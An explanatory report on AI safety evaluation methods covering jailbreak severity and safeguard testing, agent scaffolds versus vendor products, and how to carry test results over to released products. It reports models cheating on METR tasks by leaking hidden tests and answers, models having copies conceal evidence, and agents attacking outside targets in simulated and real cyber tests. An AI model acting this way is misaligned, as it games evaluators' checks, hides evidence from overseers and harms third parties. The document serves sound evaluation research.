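In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with another set of safeguards and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In June, it had made a different claim, that no one had found a universal jailbreak. Between the two statements, Anthropic proposed a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can use it in an attack, and how easily they can find it. A universal jailbreak might fall below the critical level if it adds little or takes rare skill to use.

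Severity ratings on this scale can also become outdated. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before any other tool could find the flaw. Today the same model behaviour would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 and reported that it refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests in Astra's system card leave out the production filters, so a filter update doesn't make them outdated, but they measure only one layer of protection. The card's fixed set of attacks also favours Astra in comparisons, because OpenAI had designed them to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used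 to generate training data, to see whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI tested the full system with old jailbreaks and new searches for jailbreaks. Repeating old attacks can reveal whether an update has reopened a known weakness. New searches are needed because a system that blocks all the old attacks can still be vulnerable to others.

### What testers should require

Evaluators need a configuration that stays fixed while they test it. The developer can give each filter, rule set and system prompt a version label and promise not to change them on the test endpoint. Because that endpoint is separate, the developer can still repair the live product immediately. Before starting, and whenever a new version arrives, the evaluator can send a few requests that the system should block and a few that it should allow. This could reveal a faulty configuration while there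 is still time to replace it.

The developer also needs to tell the evaluator when the safeguards change, both during the test and after release. Otherwise, the evaluator might keep citing a result for safeguards that no longer exist. It is most useful if the developer specifies which component changed and whether the change was meant to block more, block less or stop a particular attack.

After each fix, the evaluator should repeat the successful attacks and then spend a similar amount of time looking for new ones. Suppose a team needs six hours to find a universal jailbreak, the developer blocks it, and the team finds another after seven hours. The fix worked, but the safeguards are hardly stronger. If the second search takes 60 hours under the same conditions, the safeguards have probably improved. The evaluator should also repeat some harmless requests, since the July filter on Fable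 5 blocked more ordinary programming work.

Testing doesn't have to continue until a search finds nothing. Before it begins, the developer and evaluator can agree on how much expert effort the safeguards should withstand, what access the experts will have and what counts as a successful attack. This would answer a developer who objects that the process might never end, given that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round with GPT-5.6. Anthropic's expectation of several days is a start, but it leaves unclear whether answers to single questions count. If they did, the safeguards would have failed with UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5, but if an attack had to complete long agent tasks, the outcome would still have been open when the model launched.

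## Choosing between the evaluator's agent scaffold and the vendor's product

Evaluators who test a model as an agent also have to choose its scaffold, which can be their own or the product in which the developer sells the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This choice can change a score a lot. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2, a scaffold built by the benchmark's makers.

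### How a scaffold works

A language model only writes text, so other software has to run the commands it writes. The standard simple design is ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), which Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, traces to a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some general instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor.
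2. The model reasons. It might write that it needs to know which test fails.
3. The model acts by requesting a tool in a fixed format, in this case a command that runs the tests.
4. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, so that the model can observe the result.
5. The model reasons again with this new information. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

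Even this simple loop leaves many decisions to the scaffold's author. If the model makes a small formatting mistake in a tool request, one scaffold might return an explanation of the error and let it try again, while another might end the run. If a command prints 50,000 lines, the scaffold's rules determine which ones the model sees. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, cites a survey of the source code of 13 coding agents. Each agent had between 0 and 37 tools, and together they used seven ways of shortening a long history.

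Evaluators' own scaffolds can be more elaborate than ReAct. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe. Before every action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

### What a vendor harness adds

A vendor harness usually has the same loop at its centre. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. The additions around the loop can affect a test in several ways:

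- **Context compression** replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary, so that the agent can work for longer.
- **Planning tools**, such as to-do lists, help the model keep track of a long task. They can also make it stick to a bad plan.
- **Sub-agents** are further copies of the model that the main agent starts for part of the work. Claude Code uses them to search through code, for example.
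- **Tuned prompts** tell the model how to work. The prompts in Claude Code and Codex are much longer and more detailed than METR's.
- **Permissions** determine which actions need a user's approval. In an automated test nobody is there to give it, so the evaluator has to approve everything in advance or let some runs stall.

METR notes that the developers have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own model families. A developer can also train a model inside its harness, so that the model practises with that harness's tools and prompts during reinforcement learning and may work less well with others. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of this training a model has had. METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, would use the Codex harness much better than GPT-5 did.

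### The case for a common scaffold

If every model runs in the same scaffold, differences between their scores can't come from the vendors' products. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customising the software for each model risks tuning it to the test.

Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) justifies building the benchmark's first scaffold, also called Terminus, by arguing that products such as Claude Code and Codex are not the best scientific instruments, partly because some often stop to ask for approval. Products can also hide settings that the evaluator needs to control. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that some products fix or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can neither see nor correct.

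The same scaffold may suit one model better than another. In Terminus 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 70.7% to 54.8%. When each model ran in its own developer's product, GPT-5.4 won by 77.3% to 67.1%. If an evaluator had reported only the Terminus scores, they would have been accurate for that scaffold, but a reader could easily have concluded that GPT-5.4 was the weaker agent.

The interface between the scaffold and the server can also put a model at a disadvantage. Many scaffolds use one standard interface for every developer's models, although some models work better through their developer's own. Epoch AI cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer interface. An evaluator can use each developer's recommended interface while keeping the prompts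 and tools the same for every model.

### The case for the vendor's own product

Most people who use a model as an agent do so through a product, whose prompts, permissions and checks affect what the agent does. It therefore makes sense to test the product when the claim is about what users will experience. Epoch AI also recommends using leading products to assess the most advanced capabilities, because developers have put a lot of work into these products.

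When a model is tested only in its vendor's product, nobody can separate the model's effect on the score from the software's. The first Terminal-Bench 3.0 results cover each model in only one product. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Codex, and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% in Claude Code. The two combinations did about equally well, but Sol could be the better model in a worse harness, or the reverse. Comparisons within one harness are easier to interpret, such as Fable 5's 12.7-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

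"The vendor's product" may also refer to more than one product. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The gap is only eight of the benchmark's 101 tasks, but Astra would rank first with its Codex score and tie for second with its ChatGPT score.

Two products may serve different weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updates in August, states that ChatGPT received a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex kept the July version. An evaluator who compared the two products that month would have compared different checkpoints as well as different harnesses.

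### The case for the best of several

To support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, evaluators need to know the most it can do. An attacker can try many scaffolds and keep the best one, so an evaluator who tries only one may underestimate the model.

The extra runs cost money, and good scaffolds take time to build. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and gave the rest less attention. Uneven effort like this can distort a comparison. An evaluator who has a model for only three days may have to choose between trying a second scaffold and repeating the test in the first.

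Taking the highest of several scores also rewards luck, as it did with Meta's private variants on LMArena. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on practice tasks and then testing it on tasks they held back. The result is still not an upper limit on what the model can do, because somebody may build a better scaffold later.

For these reasons, the best choice probably depends on the kind of claim the evaluator wants to make. A common scaffold is best for ranking models, the vendor's product for measuring how users' agents behave, and the highest-scoring of several scaffolds for ruling out a dangerous ability. An evaluator with little time can run all the tasks in a common scaffold and a sample of them in the vendor's product. If the scores on the sample are close, the common scaffold is probably adequate for that model. If they differ by 20 points, the evaluator knows that one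 of the scaffolds is lowering the model's score.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR mostly uses the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, and sceptics have asked whether commercial products would do better. In a discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's best-known measurements, one commenter said there was a general consensus that OpenAI's models work best in Codex.

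METR checked this in February 2026. It had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It made small changes to the products, such as telling the agent how much of its token budget it had used. It also read transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse, in case its own set-up was at fault, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs.

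METR compared the results by time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. To find out whether the differences could be chance, it used bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each:

| Model | Scaffolds | Share of samples in which the product won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code against ReAct | 50.7% |
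| GPT-5 | Codex against Triframe | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the evaluator's scaffold and the vendor's product were about equally likely to be better. For GPT-5, Triframe looked better than Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why the products didn't perform better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are mainly for people who check the agent's work as it goes, whereas in METR's tasks the agent works unsupervised.

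METR also considered whether the products needed more tokens, but giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times the budget hardly changed the preliminary result. The wide uncertainty in time horizons is a more serious limitation, because the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. METR had also matched each model with a suitable scaffold. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The comparison therefore shows that a well-chosen simple scaffold can match a product, not that any simple scaffold can.

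### One model under several agents on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench team has run six recent models both in their developers' products and in Terminus 2. These are its results on version 2.1:

| Model | Developer's product | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
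| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The products did better with five of the six models, though most of the gaps could be due to chance. If the team ran each task five times, as its instructions for submissions require, each score comes from 445 runs and has a standard error of about two points. Chance is least likely to explain the gap for Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse in Google's own product.

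Some other models depend far more on their harness. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in Codex and 36.9% in Terminus 2, a gap of 29 points. Training with Codex could explain the gap, but so could a fault in how Terminus 2 handled the model. OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have no such gap. It scored 87.4% in Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.27% in Terminus 2. Astra may be better at using unfamiliar tools, or the remaining tasks may be too hard for it in any harness.

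Other benchmarks also show small gaps between scaffolds for recent models. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design software for other agents to use, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 45.1% in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and 44.1% in Codex. In Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.9% in Claude Code and 65.9% in GitHub Copilot. The older Opus 4.6 did slightly better in Copilot.

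A widely quoted example comes from the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0. qepo17's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a personal web page, copied leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 in six different agents. ForgeCode scored highest, at 81.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored lowest, at 58.0%. qepo17 concluded that Anthropic had paired the best model with one of the weakest harnesses.

Part of that gap came from faulty tasks. When version 2.1 of the benchmark corrected 28 tasks, Opus 4.6's score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2. This moved Claude Code from five points behind Terminus 2 to six points ahead. ForgeCode might also have gained from the corrections, so nobody can calculate how much of its 24-point lead would remain on the corrected tasks.

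Some of the old tasks had allowed too little time, memory or processing power for valid solutions to finish. Such limits would most affect an agent that runs more programs at once. When Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from strict limits to none, success rates rose as the limits became looser. Evaluators who compare scaffolds therefore need to give each one enough computing resources, or they may measure which scaffold uses the fewest.

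### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The largest of these comparisons, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds written for each of three benchmarks with a general scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on repairing software. They concluded that using a general scaffold substantially reduces accuracy.

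They also found that models differ in which scaffold suits them. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. An evaluator who used either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company. Running Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and running GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

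The general scaffold's apparent weakness on the third benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, was largely a grading error. The benchmark has agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined the published records of nine models, in which the general scaffold trailed the specialised one by 13 points on tasks that involve the airline's database. But the benchmark grades a conversation only after it formally ends, and the general scaffold often sent a last message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the specialised scaffold, and the leaderboard stored the ungraded runs as failures.

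When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, even by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but left the old scores in place.

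Liu's correction doesn't affect the results on scientific papers and software repair, but it shows that two scaffolds can look different because the test ends differently in each. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the share of runs that the grader scored.

The leaderboard's costs also contained an error. Liu found that its software had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported tokens in 70 of 134 runs. If this happened to Sonnet 4's browsing run and not to GPT-5's, the real difference in cost would be more than fourfold instead of ninefold.

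A scaffold can contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that another scaffold for TAU-bench included test tasks among the examples in its prompt, and they withdrew the results obtained with it. A scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. In one case, the benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if the agent couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

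### How much the scaffold matters in general

Estimates of the scaffold's effect vary with the model and the task. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. On simple question-answering tests, the prompt matters much less. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with an OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been chance.

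Starace tried to isolate the effect with GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 139 questions in each of three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was ReAct, another wrote a plan before it started, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

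The 28-point gap is uncertain for two reasons. A software fault stopped many of the Opus runs, and the gap is only 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may have caused some of the difference. The study is better evidence against Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, so evaluators can't assume that the choice of scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

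The scaffold may matter less for some safety tests. Starace cites a study by Gringras (2026) with 62,808 results from six frontier models, which found that the scaffold had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. That is reassuring for question-based tests, but it is weaker evidence about agents that act for hours, because a permission system can stop an action that the model has already chosen.

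### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. The guide is a useful precedent, because an evaluator who sets up a vendor's product badly may blame the model for the result. OpenAI also gave METR the final checkpoint, a railfree version, access to the raw reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The evaluation showed that a time horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating.

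METR ran Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

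The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The same runs can give different time horizons depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a human 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its 50% time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the evaluator excludes the four runs with cheating, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six, so the horizon is about 16 hours.

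Each rule for scoring cheating can give a misleading result. A model that took a shortcut might also have managed the honest solution, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for reading a hidden answer, which a real task wouldn't contain. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate is not very informative.

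METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks aren't reliable for horizons as long as 270 hours. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### How prompts and task wording affect cheating

METR believes that the rate of cheating depends on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks, as well as on the model's tendencies. This is plausible, since an instruction to make every test pass may encourage an agent to cheat on the tests, while one that names the forbidden shortcuts leaves less room for misunderstanding. A cheating rate measured in METR's ReAct scaffold may therefore be higher or lower than Sol's rate in Codex, which has different prompts.

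Some outside evidence supports METR's view. Terminal-Bench 3.0 lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to look for solutions to the specific task, and reports that this instruction was surprisingly effective. An explicit rule also made a large difference when UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside targets. But METR did not publish a comparison of wordings for Sol, so the size of the effect on METR's results is unknown.

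Evaluators could learn more by repeating the tasks on which the model cheated and explicitly banning the shortcut it used. If the model then solves a task honestly, the original failure understated its ability. If it fails, it probably can't solve the task without the shortcut. If it cheats again, that is much stronger evidence that it tends to cheat. Running the same tasks in Codex would show whether the vendor's prompts change the behaviour.

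METR drew some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had found and reported incidents inside the company, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. This inference is weaker for a model that takes care to hide what it does. METR pointed out that some of the reported incidents involved attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. It added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

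OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Whether a test of the base model covers its "pro" mode

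Developers also sell modes that use several copies of the same model for one request. Some run several attempts in parallel and combine them or choose the best, and others divide the work among agents. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch post, the company introduced an "ultra" setting for Sol that coordinates four agents by default. It published these comparisons:

| Test | Sol | Sol with ultra |
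|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (reproducing flaws in browser software) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

Both columns use the same weights, so ultra works like an additional scaffold. Codex offers it to subscribers on the Plus plan and above, while ChatGPT's separate Pro mode requires a more expensive plan. Developers can build something similar through the API. An evaluator who sends ordinary requests to Sol's endpoint tests none of these modes.

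The possible gain from repeated attempts depends on how the failures are distributed. If a model has a probability p of solving a task and makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of four is correct is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%. The product reaches that figure only if it can recognise the correct attempt. If it picks one at random, the chance is still 20%.

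The formula can greatly overstate the gain when an evaluator applies it to an average score. If Sol had a 71.2% chance of solving each SEC-Bench Pro task, at least one of four independent agents would succeed 99.3% of the time, but Ultra scored 74.3%. One likely reason is that Sol solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so more agents help with only the few in between. Ultra's agents also share work instead of repeating it. Evaluators can get a better estimate by running the base model several times on each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once.

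OpenAI argues that it can rely on the base model's results because the pro mode has the same weights. Anyone with access to the base model could also send the same question several times and ask the model to choose the best answer. A thorough test of the weights should cover what such users could achieve. But most tests use a limited number of attempts and one or two scaffolds, so a base model just below a danger threshold could cross it in pro mode.

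OpenAI acted on this concern in 2025, when it ran separate biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because GPT-5 was already close to the "High" threshold. OpenAI published two later comparisons in its GPT-5.6 system card. On a test of designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 scored 13.8% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5%, with a warning line of 90%. On a test of recognising which protein binds to a target, they scored 0.4% and 0.0%, with a warning line of 30%. On both tests, GPT-5.5's score alone would have led to the same conclusion.

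Results about the base model's tendencies carry over less easily to the pro mode. If one agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, at least one of four independent agents will do so in about 3.9%. The product may discard that agent's answer, but it can't take back an email the agent sent or restore a file it deleted. If the product selects solutions that pass a set of tests, it may also be more likely to select one from an agent that cheated. Evaluators who have tested only the base model can accept its capability results if those are far below the threshold, but they need to run the pro mode to find out how its agents behave together.

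## Carrying a test result over to the released product

Evaluators often finish with a score for a configuration that no customer can use. The checkpoint was early, the filters were off, or the scaffold was their own. Readers mostly want to know about the released product, so somebody has to argue from one to the other. Evaluators can do this in four steps:

1. List every difference between the tested and released configurations. Differences in the situation belong on the list too, such as whether the agent can reach the internet and whether it can tell that somebody is testing it.
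2. For each difference, state whether it probably makes the product's score higher or lower, and why. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer.
3. Repeat part of the test on the product, or on something closer to it, to check the differences that could raise the risk.
4. Reduce the claim to what the list and the repeated test support.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests an early checkpoint on 400 laboratory-planning tasks with the filters off. The checkpoint scores 45%, below the developer's warning line of 60%.

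| Difference in the product | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Filters on | Down |
| Smaller token budget | Down |
| Two more weeks of reinforcement learning | Up |
| Vendor's scaffold | Unknown |

The evaluator can't add these effects up, because nobody knows how large each one is. So it repeats 100 of the tasks on the final checkpoint in the vendor's scaffold, with the filters still off and the same budget. The score on those tasks rises by 3 points, give or take 6. Even a gain of 9 points would put the full set at 54%, so the evaluator can still claim that the final model is below the warning line on these tasks. It can't claim that the product scores 45%, or that a better scaffold wouldn't raise the score.

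### Why a less restricted version may not give a ceiling

It is tempting to replace this work with a general argument. If the tested version had fewer restrictions, its score may look like a ceiling for the product:

1. The tested version had fewer restrictions than the product.
2. A restriction can only lower the score.
3. Nothing else about the product raises the score.
4. Therefore, the product can't score higher than the tested version did.

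Premise 2 is true of a filter that only blocks answers. It can fail if the filter passes requests to a model that handles them better, or if removing the refusals damaged the tested version. Premise 3 fails if the product has later weights, a better scaffold or a mode that runs several agents at once. The conclusion also treats the measured score as the limit of the version's ability, although a larger budget might have raised that score.

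The argument works best for capabilities, when the checkpoint, scaffold and budget are the same and the product only adds blocking. For an agent's conduct, the reverse of premise 2 can be true. A restriction can make misconduct more likely, because an agent that finds its permitted route blocked may look for a forbidden one.

### Why similar versions may behave differently

Developers often describe a tested checkpoint as representative of the final model. The reasoning behind this is roughly:

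1. The two versions are similar, according to the developer or to some shared tests.
2. Versions that are similar in those respects are also similar in whatever the evaluator measured.
3. Any remaining difference is too small to change the conclusion.
4. Therefore, the score holds for the product.

The o3 and Llama 4 Maverick cases show that a shared name does not establish premise 1. A small test that finds "no significant difference" does not establish it either. If each version attempts 100 different tasks and succeeds on about 80%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a large gap.

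Premise 2 can fail even if the versions agree perfectly on the shared test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed several models in a simulated cyber exercise in which an agent was about to attack an outsider. When the researchers asked directly, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both consistently answered that going ahead would harm a real person, so an evaluator who compared only these answers would have judged the two models alike. But in separate runs where the models simply resumed the task, Opus 4.8 often continued the attack, while Opus 5.5 never did.

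Premise 3 depends on how close the score is to the threshold. A five-point difference hardly matters if the score is 30 points below the threshold, but it could reverse the conclusion if the score is three points below.

### Whether a model can inherit a stronger model's result

Anthropic used a third argument for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, treating the upper bound on their risk as "inherited" from a stronger model. Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than it seems to:

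1. The stronger model is at least as capable as the new one in every respect that matters for the risk.
2. The developer's judgement that the stronger model was safe enough was correct.
3. The new model will have no more users and no weaker safeguards than that judgement assumed.
4. The new model's tendencies are no worse.
5. Therefore, the new model is safe enough too.

For capabilities, applying a stronger model's test results to a weaker one is reasonable and saves a lot of testing. If the stronger model can't design a new pathogen, a clearly weaker one almost certainly can't either. But a lower benchmark score doesn't always mean less ability, as Opus 4.8's early stopping in the training-speed test showed.

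Premise 2 can be weak if the first assessment was. METR's tasks, for instance, were too easy to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, so any bound carried over from that test to another model would be just as uncertain. Premise 3 fails if the developer gave the stronger model only to a few partners and then releases the weaker one to everybody, because a modest ability available to millions of people may be more dangerous than a greater one available to a few dozen companies.

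Premise 4 has little to do with how strong a model is. In 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8% of runs, while the newer Opus 5.5 never tried. If evaluators had applied Opus 5.5's result to Opus 4.8 without testing it, they would have missed this behavior. Evaluators can carry over a bound on what a model can do, but they need to test separately what it tends to do.

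### How much of the test to repeat

The number of tasks an evaluator has to repeat depends on how precisely they need to know the difference between the versions. Suppose that both succeed on about 80% of tasks, and that the evaluator wants a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points on the difference. If each version gets its own random sample of n tasks, the interval extends in each direction by

h = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

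where p is the success rate. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p) / h² = 3.84 × 0.32 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,370 tasks per version.

The evaluator needs this many partly because one sample may happen to contain harder tasks than the other. Using the same tasks for both versions removes that source of error. Let b be the share of tasks that only the tested version solves and c the share that only the product solves. The difference between the scores is c − b, and

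h = 1.96 × √((b + c − (c − b)²) / n).

When the two scores are close, the squared term is nearly zero. What matters then is b + c, the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 10%,

n = 1.96² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 430 tasks.

If the evaluator saved the first version's result on each task, only the 430 runs on the product are new.

Suppose the product then does better on 24 of the 430 tasks and worse on 19. Its score is 1.2 points higher (5 ÷ 430), with an interval from −1.8 to +4.2. The evaluator can rule out a gain of 5 points but not a gain of 3.

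The saving from shared tasks depends on how often the two versions disagree, which a small pilot can estimate. If all the tasks are equally hard and the two versions succeed or fail independently, the expected disagreement rate is 32%, and the evaluator would again need about 1,370 tasks.

Repeated runs change the calculation because some disagreements are only noise: a model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. Call the variance from such noise W, and the variance from real differences between the versions V. With k runs per task on each version,

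n = 1.96² × (V + W/k) / h².

In the example, V + W is 0.10. Running every task twice reduces the number of tasks needed from 430 to about 215 if all of that is noise, but doesn't reduce it if none is. Running 86 tasks five times therefore doesn't generally count as testing 430 tasks, although it may be enough for a claim about those 86 tasks alone.

Related tasks also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the tasks come in groups of m, such as several questions about one program, and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the evaluator needs about 950 tasks instead of 430.

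Few outside evaluators have time to run that many agent tasks. With 100 shared tasks and 10% disagreement, the interval is about 6 points either way. That is precise enough when the score is 20 points from the threshold.

These formulas work poorly for rare misconduct. When a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, a simpler rule gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 runs without misconduct to show that a product misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs.

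### Comparing a chatbot's app with its API

Evaluators often run a test through the API and then want to apply the result to the chat app. The app may add a system prompt, web search, memory and a router, and may use a different reasoning setting. To measure the combined effect, the evaluator can ask both the same questions on the same days, from a new account with memory switched off. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which came from the app.

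Using the same questions in both configurations is especially useful here, because the evaluator may have to enter them in the app by hand. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, adding the near-final claude.ai prompt reduced the share of requests that received harmful help from about 3.1% to 1.5%. If both figures come from the same requests, the two configurations gave different results on between 1.6% and 4.6% of them. Measuring the difference to within one percentage point would then take about 600 to 1,760 requests.

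Anthropic's comparison covers only the prompt, so the gap between the real app and the API could be larger or smaller than it found. If the app and the API give different results, the evaluator can add the app's known parts to the API one at a time and see which closes the gap.

### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

A finding about conduct is harder to carry over than a benchmark score, and a UK AISI cyber test is a good example of how to do it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute had seven models try to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. One of the ten was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*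 (2026).

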